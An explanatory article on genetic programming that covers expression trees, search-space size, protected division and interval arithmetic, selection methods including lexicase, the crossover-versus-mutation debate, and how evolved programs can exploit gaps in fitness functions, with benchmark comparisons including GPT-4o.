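# Genetic programming: evolving programs as expression trees, and why they exploit the tests that score them

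## What genetic programming is and how it differs from a genetic algorithm

Genetic programming is a method for finding a computer program by evolving it. A person supplies building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and an input x, along with code that scores any program made from them. The computer assembles a population of programs at random, runs and scores each one, and makes new programs out of parts of the better ones. The method grew out of the older genetic algorithm, and both belong to evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques that imitate natural selection. Engineers have used genetic programming to fit formulas to measurements and to design circuits, industrial controllers and antennas.

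### The evolutionary loop

Genetic programming and genetic algorithms run the same loop. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually generated at random, so nearly all are bad. A fitness function automatically scores each candidate. The algorithm then picks parents at random, favouring those with better scores. It makes children mostly by crossover, which replaces part of one parent with part of another, and sometimes by mutation, which changes part of a single parent. The children form the next generation, and the loop repeats until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

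Selection is deliberately left partly to chance, so a poor candidate can still become a parent and the best one is not guaranteed to. If a single early success produced the whole next generation, the population would lose its variety and crossover would have little left to combine. Because of this randomness, a run can never guarantee a result, as Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) acknowledge in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*.

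The two methods differ in what the population contains. In a genetic algorithm, each candidate is usually a fixed-length string that encodes a solution, and separate code must decode the string before anyone can judge it. In genetic programming, the candidates are programs that, "when executed, are the candidate solutions", as Koza and Poli write in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*.

### One task, two methods

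Suppose someone has 21 data points that follow x² + x + 1, at x = −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0, and wants to recover the formula. Each point is a fitness case, an input paired with its correct output. Either method can score a candidate the same way, by adding up the absolute differences between its outputs and the correct ones, so a perfect candidate scores zero.

To use a genetic algorithm, the designer must first choose the form of the answer. If the form is ax² + bx + c, each candidate is three numbers, a, b and c, which the designer's code puts into the formula.

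In genetic programming, the designer doesn't fix the form of the formula, but supplies the parts to build it from: the four arithmetic operations, x, and random constants between −5 and 5. Each candidate is an expression tree, a program drawn as a tree with operations at the inner nodes and inputs or constants at the leaves. Poli and colleagues work through the task with a toy population of four random trees. The table shows each tree with the three numbers that would represent the same formula in a genetic algorithm.

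| Formula | Genetic algorithm (a, b, c) | Expression tree, written out | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (x + 1) − 0 | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 + (x × x) | 11.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 + 0 | 17.98 |
| x | (0, 1, 0) | x × ((−1) − (−2)) | 28.7 |

None of the starting programs in the worked run is right, but the first two, x² + 1 and x + 1, each contain part of the target, x² + x + 1. Crossover replaces one x in the first program's x × x with the x + 1 from the second. The child is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which multiplies out to x² + x + 1 and has an error of zero. A genetic algorithm could produce the same result from the same parents, written as the coefficient strings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), by cutting both strings after the first number. Joining the 1 from the first string to the 1, 1 from the second gives (1, 1, 1).

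Those draws were lucky, and the book describes its example as contrived. Real populations contain thousands of programs, and a run is unlikely to produce an exact answer after one generation.

If the data followed x³ instead, the genetic algorithm would return the best parabola it could find, even if the fit was bad, because its three numbers can only describe a parabola. Genetic programming could build x × x × x from the ingredients it already has. But no finite combination of the four arithmetic operations, x and constants equals the exponential function exactly, so on exponential data it could only approximate, unless the designer had included that function among the ingredients.

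*Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) names two features that distinguish genetic programming from related evolutionary methods. The candidates are structures that a computer can execute, and they have no fixed size, so their size and architecture evolve along with their behaviour. Because of the first feature, each candidate is both data and code, as McDermott and O'Reilly (2012) point out in *Genetic Programming*. The algorithm treats a program as data when it cuts and splices it, and runs it as code to score it. The genetic algorithm above runs only code that its designer wrote, whereas genetic programming also runs the programs it evolves.

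### How much there is to search

The designer fixes the genetic algorithm's search space by choosing the encoding. With ten bits for each of a, b and c, there are 2³⁰ possible strings, a little over a billion, and the algorithm can only search among those.

Trees have no such ceiling. If every operation takes two arguments, a tree with n operations has n + 1 leaves. With four operations to choose from and two kinds of leaf (x or a constant), the number of different trees is

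Cₙ × 4ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹

where Cₙ, the nth Catalan number, counts the possible shapes. The winning tree above has three operations, and there are 5,120 trees of that size. With five operations there are about 2.75 million, and with ten about 36 trillion. The values of the constants come on top of that. *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming* (2023) gives the general bound: for m input variables, o operations and trees of at most l nodes, the count grows no faster than in proportion to (4(m + 1)o)^((l − 1)/2). Here that works out at a factor of up to 32 for each further operation.

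The raw count overstates the difficulty, because many trees are the same formula written differently. The first tree in the table is x + 1 with a pointless subtraction of zero attached. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) measured how much this matters. Its authors kept the formulas small enough to enumerate completely, removed the duplicates, and were left with a set orders of magnitude smaller than the full space. They then ran genetic programming on two real datasets, one on the flow of fluid in rough pipes and one on the dynamics of galaxies. It visited only a small fraction of the distinct formulas and kept scoring new versions of ones it had already tried. (Symbolic regression, in the title, is the usual name for finding a formula's form and its numbers together.)

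For very small formulas, evolution may be unnecessary, because a program can simply try them all. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?* (2026) takes this approach to an open question in cosmology. According to *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), a typical limit is a tree of ten nodes, which takes around 200 hours of processor time, and even a much larger computer would extend the limit by about one node at most. The tree for x² + x + 1 has seven nodes, but many useful formulas exceed the limit. Evolution can search among these larger formulas, though it doesn't guarantee finding the best one. It also becomes less reliable as formulas grow. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, reports that every known method gets worse at recovering the true formula as its size increases.

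Genetic programming is therefore the wrong tool when the designer already knows the form of the answer. Poli and colleagues, who advocate the method, acknowledge that a search over fixed-size candidates, such as a genetic algorithm, may then be more efficient because it does not have to discover the solution's size and shape. If the form is ax² + bx + c, even a genetic algorithm is unnecessary, because ordinary least squares finds the three numbers directly. A genetic algorithm is useful when the designer knows which quantities to set but has no formula for setting them, as with a dozen dimensions of a machine part that can be tested only in a simulator.

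Genetic programming suits problems where the hard part is finding the shape of the solution and an approximate answer will do. One of the book's examples is a satellite antenna designed in 2004 for a NASA mission. Nobody could derive the best shape on paper, but good simulators could score any shape the search produced.

### Where the method came from

McDermott and O'Reilly trace the idea of genetic programming to Alan Turing, who in 1950 likened the search for a learning machine to evolution. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

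The classic genetic algorithm comes from John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Ten years later, Nichael Cramer used the approach to evolve short programs that multiply two numbers. His first language, JB, stored a program as a list of statements, and crossover worked badly on it. His second, TB, nested each statement inside the one that called it, which turned the list into a tree, according to Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer*. McDermott and O'Reilly call Cramer the first to use tree-structured programs with operators suited to them, although Richard Forsyth had evolved small tree-shaped classification rules in 1981.

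John Koza turned the idea into a field. In *Hierarchical Genetic Algorithms Operating on Populations of Computer Programs* (1989), he applied one method to unrelated tasks, including learning logical functions, planning how a robot should stack blocks and recognising simple patterns. His 1992 book covered many more test problems and used very little mutation, so that nobody could mistake the method for random search. McDermott and O'Reilly count swapping subtrees among Koza's main innovations, but Langdon's notes suggest that Cramer's TB already did this.

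Trees are still the most common way to store an evolved program. Linear genetic programming instead uses a list of instructions that read from and write to a few memory slots. Poli and colleagues report that when those instructions are real machine code, a run can be several orders of magnitude faster because it needs no interpreter. Graph-based systems let a program compute an intermediate result once and use it in several later steps. One of them, Cartesian genetic programming, writes the graph as groups of three whole numbers, two for the sources of a node's inputs and one for the function it applies. Grammatical evolution also stores a candidate as a string of whole numbers, but uses a grammar to turn the string into a program. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the system divides the next number by the number of options and uses the remainder to select one, counting from zero. For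 example, 7 divided by two options leaves 1, which selects the second option. These last two systems closely resemble genetic algorithms internally, but they count as genetic programming because the computer turns the string into a program and runs it to score it.

### The score and the goal

Turing's experimenter could have looked at a machine and rejected it. A genetic programming run scores thousands of programs in each generation, too many for a person to judge this way, so the designer's goals affect the search only through the fitness function. Koza and Poli write that the purpose of this measure is to specify what the human wants. Poli and colleagues call it the "primary (and often sole)" means of conveying the problem's requirements to the system. In the toy task, the designer wants a formula that is right across the whole range from −1 to 1, but the search receives only a sum of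 21 gaps.

That sum is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the search optimises in place of what the designer wants. Improving the sum usually brings the program closer to what the designer wants, or the method would never have worked. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There are two different ways a program can score well without being what the designer wanted, and both are possible in the toy task.

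One is overfitting, which means doing well on the cases used in the search and worse on new cases of the same task. An example is x² + x + 1 plus the product (x + 1) × (x + 0.9) × … × (x − 1), which has one factor for each of the 21 data points. At every data point one of the factors is zero, so the product is zero and the total error is still zero. Between the points the product is not zero, and multiplying it by a large enough constant can make the formula's error there arbitrarily large. A search is unlikely to find so large a tree, but if it did, the tree would get the same score as the right answer.

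An exploit is behaviour that earns a high score through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task. The evaluator is all the code that runs a candidate and returns its fitness, including any tests, timers, files and simulators. In Poli and colleagues' set-up, division by zero returns 1, so that no candidate can crash that way. If a designer instead kept ordinary division and had the scoring code skip any point where a candidate crashed, the program 1 ÷ (x − x) would crash at all 21 points. The scoring code would skip them all and report a total error of zero.

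The program 1 ÷ (x − x) is also easier to find than the correct formula, x² + x + 1. It has two operations instead of three, and any constant would work in place of its 1, while the correct tree needs exactly the right constants. Testing on new values of x would reveal the overfitted formula, but 1 ÷ (x − x) would crash on those values too and get another perfect score as long as the same code did the scoring.

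## Running a search over expression trees

Before a run, the designer writes two lists. The terminal set lists the possible leaves of a tree, usually the inputs and some constants. The function set lists the possible inner nodes. In the toy task, the terminals are x and the random constants, and the functions are the four arithmetic operations. The tree-building code draws a number for each constant, which then stays fixed. Neither list has to be arithmetic. A program that controls a robot might have a leaf that returns the distance to a wall and a function that turns the robot. For circuit design, Poli and colleagues describe functions that each add a component, such as a transistor, to a circuit as the program runs.

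The two lists must be sufficient, meaning that at least one combination of their items solves the problem. AND, OR and NOT, together with the input variables, are sufficient for every problem about true-or-false functions. Designers usually can't check sufficiency in advance, because they don't know the formula behind the data and so can't tell whether it contains, for example, a logarithm. They usually respond by adding a few extra functions. Poli and colleagues report that this rarely slows the search much, though it can bias the search in unexpected ways.

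The function set also needs closure, which means that every function must accept any value that a function or terminal might return. Crossover cuts trees at random places and joins the pieces without checking that they fit, so any output can become any input. An ordinary "if" breaks closure because it takes a true-or-false test and two numbers, and crossover can put a number where the test should be. One replacement takes four numbers, a, b, c and d, and returns c if a is less than b, and d otherwise. Division takes and returns only numbers, but it also breaks closure because it has no answer when the divisor is zero.

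### Protected division and what it lets in

Koza solved this with protected division, written %, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero, as in the toy task. This ensures closure because division now returns a number for any two numbers.

As a useful side effect, the expression x % x equals 1 for every x, including zero, so the search can easily build an exact 1. A random draw between −5 and 5 would almost never produce one.

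Other side effects are harmful. In (x − x) % x the numerator is always zero, so the expression equals 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where the protection rule makes it 1. A program can correct its error at the data point x = 0 by adding a suitable multiple of this expression to its output, which stays the same everywhere else. If the data include x = 3, a multiple of (x − x) % (x − 3) can correct the error there. With one such term per data point, a program could reach a perfect score while its output between the points stayed as bad as before.

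Protection also applies only when the divisor is exactly zero. Suppose the program x² + x + 1 + 0.001 % (x − 0.05) is scored on the 21 points from −1.0 to 1.0. Its divisor reaches zero halfway between the data points at 0 and 0.1. The extra term adds a total error of about 0.09 over the 21 points, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that ends the run in Poli and colleagues' worked example. At x = 0.0501, the same program is wrong by 10.

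Dick (2017) writes in *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* that evolved programs often exploit the quirks of protected operators to fit the training data and then do badly on new data.

The best-known remedy comes from Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*. He dropped the protected operators and instead checked each tree for dangerous divisions before scoring it. The check, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of each input and works up the tree, calculating the range of every operation's output:

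- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] is undefined if [c, d] contains zero

If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − 0.05 lies in [−1.05, 0.95]. That range contains zero, so the system gives the worst possible score to any tree that divides by x − 0.05, even if no data point falls near x = 0.05.

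Keijzer's other change, linear scaling, spares the search from having to find the right size and offset for its output. Before scoring a tree with outputs y against targets t, the system replaces each y with a + by, where

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² and a = t̄ − bȳ

and the bars denote averages. These are the values that minimise the squared error. On the toy task, the tree x × (x + 1) is exactly 1 too low at every point, so without scaling its total error is 21. With scaling, a and b both come out as 1 and the error is zero.

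Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010), in *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*, repeated Keijzer's comparison on the same 15 problems, running each system 150 times on each. They counted a run as a failure if its best formula did worse on new data than always guessing the average. With protected operators, 13 of the 15 problems had failed runs, and 98% of runs failed on the worst problem. Interval arithmetic and linear scaling were each unreliable alone, but together they cut the number of problems with failed runs to five and the failure rate on the worst problem to 33%.

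However, interval arithmetic also rejects some harmless programs. It treats the two x's in x × x as if they could take different values, so for x between −2 and 2 it calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the product. It therefore rejects 1 ÷ (1 + x × x) for a possible division by zero, although 1 + x² is never below 1. A designer can avoid this particular mistake by adding a separate squaring function. Pennachin and colleagues instead used affine arithmetic, which tracks the quantities that came from the same input. When they also rejected trees whose output range was far from that of the data, the failure rate on the worst problem fell to 4%.

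Dick found that interval checks can also reject a good formula. On the task of recovering x₁ to the power x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, several runs without the checks found e^(log(x₁) × x₂) or something very close to it. That formula is correct except at x₁ = 0, where the logarithm is undefined, so an interval check would have rejected it. The checks were still useful, because most runs without them did much worse. With plain unprotected operators, 82 of 100 runs found nothing meaningful. But the checks left a large share of each generation unusable as parents, and that share barely fell during the run because crossover and mutation kept producing new invalid trees. Dick therefore changed crossover and mutation themselves. After each change to a tree, his version walks up from the changed spot and replaces any operation that has become unsafe with a safe one. This greatly reduced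 the number of invalid trees and made the search better at finding formulas that held up on new data.

### Building the first population

With the lists settled, the computer builds random trees. It needs a limit on their depth, the number of steps from the root, at the top of the tree, down to the deepest leaf. There are two basic methods, and one short routine covers both:

```
random_tree(depth_left, method):
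    if depth_left is 0:
        return a random terminal
    if method is "grow":
        with probability terminals / (terminals + functions):
            return a random terminal
    f = a random function
    fill each argument of f with random_tree(depth_left - 1, method)
    return f
```

The full method picks only functions until it reaches the depth limit, so every leaf sits at the same depth. If every function takes two arguments, a full tree of depth 2 has seven nodes and one of depth 6 has 127. The grow method can pick a terminal at any point, so branches can end early and the trees vary more in shape.

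The trees that the grow method produces depend on the number of functions and terminals. With the toy task's four functions and two kinds of terminal, a third of the trees are single leaves. With the same functions but twenty input variables and a constant, 84% would be, whatever the depth limit.

Neither full nor grow gives enough variety by itself, so Koza combined them in ramped half-and-half, which is still the standard choice in the book by Poli and colleagues. It builds half the trees with full and half with grow, and spreads both halves over a range of depth limits, commonly 2 to 6. The resulting trees tend to be bushy, which helps on problems where every input matters about equally, such as deciding whether an even number of switches are on, but hurts where a few inputs dominate and the best trees are lopsided.

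A designer who already has a decent program can seed the first population with it. Adding only one copy is risky, because it may be so much better than the random programs around it that its descendants take over within a few generations, or selection may lose it by chance. Designers therefore usually fill the whole population with copies of the program, most of them mutated.

### Scoring, selecting and varying

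The scoring code runs each tree on every fitness case, evaluating an operation's arguments before the operation itself. This step takes nearly all the computing time. Poli and colleagues estimate the computation a project needs by multiplying the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average tree size and the number of fitness cases. One run of 50 generations, with 1,000 trees averaging 50 nodes and 21 fitness cases, requires 52.5 million node evaluations.

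The most common way to choose parents is tournament selection. The algorithm draws a few programs at random, compares their scores and makes the best one a parent. For crossover it holds two tournaments. Only the order of the scores counts, so a program that is a thousand times better than the rest wins no more tournaments than one that is slightly better. This keeps one early success from flooding the next generation with its children. It also means that a tiny advantage counts in full. (Lexicase selection, an alternative, compares programs one fitness case at a time instead of by their total.)

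Larger tournaments favor fitter programs more strongly. If the algorithm draws two programs from a large population, the winner comes from the top tenth 19% of the time and from the bottom half 25% of the time. If it draws seven, those figures become 52% and less than 1%.

Subtree crossover copies both parents, so that the originals can be used as parents again, and picks a random node in each copy. It then replaces the first node and everything below it with the second node and everything below that. If every function takes two arguments, more than half the nodes of any tree are leaves, so more than a quarter of crossovers would only replace one leaf with another if every node were equally likely to be picked. Koza therefore suggested picking a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10% of the time, and many systems still do.

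Subtree mutation takes one parent, picks a node, and replaces it and everything below it with a new random subtree. Point mutation visits each node and, with some small probability, swaps it for another that takes the same number of arguments, so the tree keeps its shape. In 1 + (x × x), for example, it might turn the × into a − or the 1 into an x. The search can also copy a parent into the next generation unchanged.

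Put together, a run looks like this:

```
population = N random trees
repeat:
    run every tree on every fitness case and record its error
    best = the tree with the lowest error so far
    if best is good enough, or the generations have run out:
        return best
    next_generation = [a copy of best]
    while next_generation has fewer than N trees:
        choose crossover, mutation or copying at the set rates
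        choose one or two parents by tournament
        make the child and add it to next_generation
    population = next_generation
```

The copy of the best tree is optional, but without it a run can lose a solution it has already found. McPhee, Ohs and Hutchinson (2007), in *Semantic Building Blocks in Genetic Programming*, ran a system without the copy on a four-input version of the switches problem. The system solved the problem in 20 of 38 runs, but in two of those 20 the population later lost the solution and settled on a program that got one of the 16 cases wrong.

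Settings vary a good deal between systems. The table compares general advice from Poli and colleagues with three actual set-ups. One is the default configuration of ECJ, a popular software package, as reported in White and Poulding's *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming* (2009).

| | Population | Generations | Tournament size | Crossover | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
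| Poli and colleagues (advice) | 500 or more | 10 to 50 | no figure | about 90% | about 1% |
| ECJ defaults (White and Poulding) | 1,024 | 51 | 7 | 90% | none |
| Pennachin and colleagues | 500 | about 50 | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| Dick | 200 | 250 | 3 | 30% | 70% |

All three set-ups limit trees to a depth of 17 levels. Such limits are common because trees tend to grow during a run without getting better, a problem known as bloat.

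Poli and colleagues say that many settings will work and that you usually don't need to spend long on tuning. White and Poulding give some reason to doubt this. When they tuned ECJ's crossover-only configuration separately for six standard problems, it did clearly better than the defaults on three. On five of the six, the tuned version picked leaves for crossover between 27% and 50% of the time, well above Koza's 10%.

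### One generation by hand

The four-program population from the toy task is small enough to follow through a whole generation. This time fitness is the area between the candidate's curve and the target's, x² + x + 1, from x = −1 to x = 1. Koza and Poli use this measure, which is the integral of the absolute difference between the two functions.

| Program | Tree | Target minus program | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
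| x + 1 | (x + 1) − 0 | x² | 0.67 |
| x² + 1 | 1 + (x × x) | x | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 + 0 | x² + x − 1 | 1.70 |
| x | x × ((−1) − (−2)) | x² + 1 | 2.67 |

For x + 1, the area is the integral of x² from −1 to 1, which is 2/3. For the constant 2, the area has two parts because the line crosses the target at x ≈ 0.618. The left part is 1.515 and the right part is 0.182, for a total of 1.70. Koza and Poli print 1.67. The areas give the same ranking as the sums of 21 errors, and each sum is roughly ten times the area because the points are 0.1 apart.

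Suppose each tournament draws two different programs. Then x + 1 wins half of the tournaments, x² + 1 wins a third, the constant 2 wins a sixth, and x never wins. The next generation has four places to fill.

Copying fills one of them when x + 1 wins a tournament and goes through unchanged, keeping its area of 0.67. Mutation fills another. The constant 2 wins, the algorithm picks its leaf 2, and the new random subtree is x % x. The child is (x % x) + 0, which equals 1 everywhere because protected division returns 1 at x = 0, where ordinary division would fail. Its area is 1.00, an improvement on its parent's 1.70.

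Crossover fills the last two. In the first, x + 1 is the receiving parent and x² + 1 is the donor. The algorithm picks the + in the receiver and a leaf x in the donor, and the child, x − 0, has an area of 2.67, worse than either parent. The second crossover has the same receiver and the same donor. The algorithm picks the leaf 1 in the receiver and the root of the donor, so the whole donor tree goes in where the 1 was:

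(x + 1) − 0 becomes (x + (1 + (x × x))) − 0

This equals x² + x + 1. The area is zero and the run stops.

Each parent has five nodes, so there are 25 ways to make the swap, and only this one works. Under Koza's 90/10 rule, it has a 1.5% chance of being chosen. The reverse swap is more likely to work, with a 9% chance, because replacing any leaf of 1 + (x × x) with x + 1 gives the target. After accounting for the chance of selecting the right parents, about one crossover in 57 from this population would solve the problem.

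Few real populations are in such a good position. This one contains the constants 0 and 1 exactly, which random draws would almost never produce. Larger trees also have far more places to cut. Two parents with 100 nodes each allow 10,000 swaps, and perhaps none of them helps.

Many swaps can't change a program's output. If a tree multiplies some subtree by zero, for example, replacing that subtree has no effect. McPhee and colleagues measured how often this happens on problems with true-or-false inputs, where they could work out the effect of every possible insertion. Typically, more than 75% of crossovers put the new subtree where it couldn't affect the child's output. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 500 generations. Every run solved the easy two-input and three-input switches problems, but none of the 38 runs solved the six-input version.

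### Does crossover do more than large random mutations?

Koza and Poli say the lucky crossover recombined good traits from two fairly fit parents, taking the x² from one and the x and the 1 from the other. This is the building-block account, which holds that programs that score well tend to contain useful pieces, selection makes those pieces more common, and crossover brings them together. If this account is right, crossover has an advantage over mutation because it draws its new material from programs that have already passed a test. Koza's 1992 book reported an experiment in which adding crossover helped a great deal, although White and Poulding note that it gave little detail and apparently no statistical analysis.

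The rival account is that crossover works because it makes big random changes, and that where the new piece comes from hardly matters. Jones devised a test of this for ordinary genetic algorithms in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (1995). The test uses a variant called headless chicken crossover, which keeps the procedure the same but replaces one of the two parents with a new random candidate. The changes are just as large, but members of the population no longer exchange anything. If the variant performs worse than normal crossover, the exchange was useful, and if it doesn't, crossover was only a large mutation.

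Angeline (1997), in *Subtree Crossover*, applied the test to expression trees and found that two forms of headless chicken crossover did as well as the standard kind or better. He concluded that the building-block account does not describe what subtree crossover does, and that the operator is better understood as a large mutation that can only use material already in the population. If he is right, drawing on the population is a restriction rather than a benefit. However, the evidence is narrow. According to White and Poulding, Angeline compared the operators on three problems and kept all the other settings fixed, so a different population size or tournament size might have changed the outcome.

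Sean Luke and Lee Spector ran a broader comparison, with four problems and a wide range of settings. Their first study, in 1997, had statistical flaws. *A Revised Comparison of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming* (Luke and Spector, 1998) corrected them and used three times as much data. Crossover did have some advantage, mainly in larger populations, but the difference was surprisingly small. The small difference fits Angeline's account, while the link with population size fits the building-block account, since a larger population has more pieces worth exchanging.

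To compare crossover and mutation fairly, White and Poulding tuned a crossover-only system and a mutation-only system separately for each of six problems. They tried 19,683 combinations of settings for crossover and 59,049 for mutation, which had one more setting to vary, and ran each combination twice. They then ran each tuned system 500 times, limiting each run to about 52,500 scored programs. Their main measure can be read as the chance that a random crossover run beats a random mutation run, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treated anything above 0.64 as large enough to matter.

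| Problem | Chance that crossover wins |
|---|---|
| Recover x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 0.76 |
| Recover x⁵ − 2x³ + x, with random constants available | 0.49 |
| Two boxes | 0.54 |
| Guide an ant along a trail | 0.53 |
| 11-input multiplexer | 0.94 |
| Lawnmower | 0.59 |

The choice of operator made little difference on four of the problems. White and Poulding take this as support for the idea that crossover is often just a large mutation. They add that their mutation operator was restricted, and that a more flexible version might have narrowed the gap further.

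The multiplexer is hard to reconcile with that idea, though. Three of its inputs form an address, and the program must return whichever of the other eight inputs the address names. A piece of code that handles one address correctly is useful in almost any program that gets that address wrong, so exchanging such pieces should help. The polynomial where crossover won also has a repeating structure, since it can be written as x(1 + x(1 + x(1 + x))). Two problems are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that crossover's advantage depends on whether the problem breaks into parts that are useful separately. The x² + x + 1 example does break up this way, so it is a favorable example for crossover.

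The finding by McPhee and colleagues that most crossovers can have no effect counts against subtree mutation as well as crossover. Where no inserted subtree can change the output, it doesn't matter whether the subtree comes from another program or from a random generator.

Crossover is not necessary. In *Evolving Computer Programs without Subtree Crossover*, Chellapilla (1997) evolved expression trees using only six kinds of mutation. Poli and colleagues report that a combination of six mutation operators beat earlier published results on four simple problems, but they also say that an even mix of crossover and various mutations seems to work well. Practice has moved towards using both, and in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion* (2018), Helmuth, McPhee and Spector say that most systems do so.

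For short formulas, systematic search competes with both crossover and mutation. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) argues that the only obvious structure in the space of formulas is that it contains small ones, built from a few subexpressions. A systematic search through small expressions recovered the true formula on established benchmarks more often than the leading symbolic regression methods did. Crossover and mutation change programs without any information about what the programs are for, and selection by score then filters the results. Language models, which came much later, can take the task into account when proposing changes.

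## Writing the fitness function and seeing what it selects for

Most fitness functions add up a program's errors over a list of fitness cases, as in the toy task. A case can be more than a pair of numbers. For a program that controls a robot, Poli and colleagues suggest making each case a different starting position.

Bad programs need different scores depending on how bad they are, because early in a run there are no good ones. Suppose the toy task gave one point for matching x² + x + 1 exactly and none for anything else. All four starting programs would score zero, and every tournament would be a random draw. The chance that a crossover produces the target would drop from about one in 57 to one in 152, since x + 1 and x² + 1 would no longer become parents more often than the other two. This is a mild case, because the target is only one crossover away. When a solution takes dozens of improvements,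 all-or-nothing scoring can't preserve any of them, and the run amounts to generating programs at random until one works.

### Partial credit and the half-solutions it favours

Designers therefore give partial credit. There are many ways to do this, and they don't agree on which wrong program is best. Take three programs and their errors on four cases:

| Program | Errors | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors | Cases exactly right |
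|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 9, 9 | 18 | 162 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| C | 5, 5, 0, 5 | 15 | 75 | 1 |

C scores best on the plain sum of the errors. Squaring the errors first favors B, because it gives large errors more weight, and counting correct cases favors A.

Text output is also hard to score. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collects 29 exercises from introductory programming courses to test systems that write programs from examples. Many of the exercises require printed output, which is generally scored by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the printed text into the correct text. In one exercise, the program receives four grade thresholds and a student's mark, and must print a line such as "Student has a B grade." A program that ignores the mark and always prints that line is never more than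 one edit away from correct, while a program that works out the right letter every time but prints only the letter is 21 edits away. Over the 200 training cases, edit distance alone would give the first program an error of at most 200 and the second an error of 4,200, even though only the second works out the student's grade.

True-or-false tasks have a similar weakness. In another exercise, the program must decide whether three strings are in increasing order of length. If the lengths are random numbers from 0 to 49, a program that always returns "false" gets 84% of the cases right.

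Designers can sometimes block a half-solution they have foreseen. Poli and colleagues describe a task in which a simulated ant follows a trail of food. The researchers wanted quick ants, but they capped the credit for speed so that it would not favour ants that moved fast but never finished the trail. In a project on logic circuits, each circuit's score was the percentage of output bits it got right. Only circuits that reached 100% could earn extra points for using fewer gates, so a circuit could not score well just by being small.

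### Lexicase selection

If we choose parents by summed error in tournaments between two different programs, C wins two thirds of the time, B wins a third, and A never wins. Excluding A may be a waste, because it is the only program that solves two cases and so may contain code that the final program needs.

Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, argue that summed error is the wrong basis for selection on many programming tasks. They call a task uncompromising if a solution must do as well on every single case as any program can. Ordinary software is mostly like this, since a sorting routine that fails on one list in four is broken. The design of a wind turbine may not be, because the best behaviour in light wind could rule out the best behaviour in strong wind. For uncompromising tasks they recommend lexicase selection, which never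 adds the errors together:

```
choose_parent(population, cases):
    shuffle the cases
    candidates = the whole population
    for each case in the shuffled order:
        keep only the candidates with the lowest error on this case
        if one candidate is left:
            return it
    return a random one of those left
```

With A, B and C, the first case in the shuffled order always determines the parent. A has the lowest error on cases 1 and 2, C on case 3, and B on case 4, where its error of 4 beats 5 and 9. Each case is equally likely to come first, so lexicase picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, even though A has the worst total error. If another program had tied with A on the first case, the next case would have decided between them.

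Because the order of the test cases changes for every parent, the next generation descends from programs that are good at different things. Helmuth and colleagues found that lexicase also keeps the population more varied than other methods do. Lexicase can be slow because, at worst, the work grows with the square of the population size. For 1,000 programs and 200 cases, that means 200 million comparisons per generation, against 200,000 additions for summed error. In practice, most candidates drop out after a few cases, which reduces the work.

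Lexicase favours specialists, programs that solve only part of the problem. If the population also included a program D with errors (1, 1, 1, 5), its total of 8 would be about half of any other program's, but lexicase would never pick it because it is not the best on any case. This matters most when errors are decimal numbers, because exact ties are rare and a single case usually decides the selection. A variant called epsilon-lexicase keeps every candidate within some tolerance of the best on each case. With a tolerance of 1, it would pick D every time.

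### Results on the programming benchmarks

Helmuth and Spector count a run as a success only if its final program makes no errors on the training cases or on a separate test set. By this standard, lexicase has done better than tournaments and other selection methods on both their 29 exercises and a later suite of 25 tasks, according to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024). Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, cite a survey of 54 papers in which 26 of the 29 exercises had been solved by at least one system. On the later suite, which draws on coding competitions and university homework, they report earlier results of 13 tasks solved with standard lexicase and 17 with a down-sampled version. Down-sampling scores each generation on a random subset of the cases, which takes less computation, so a run can have more generations.

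Hernandez and colleagues then ran the down-sampled version themselves, using PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language designed for the purpose. It again solved 17 of the 25 tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of 100 runs succeeded. It solved only five tasks in more than half of the runs, and solved six in three runs or fewer.

They compared these results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. GPT-4o solved 15 tasks when given only the same input and output examples, and 18 when also given a written description. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never did, so the two together solved 23. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the comparison is a poor guide to what language models can do today. But it shows that evolution, using examples alone, can find programs that a model trained on a great deal of human code missed.

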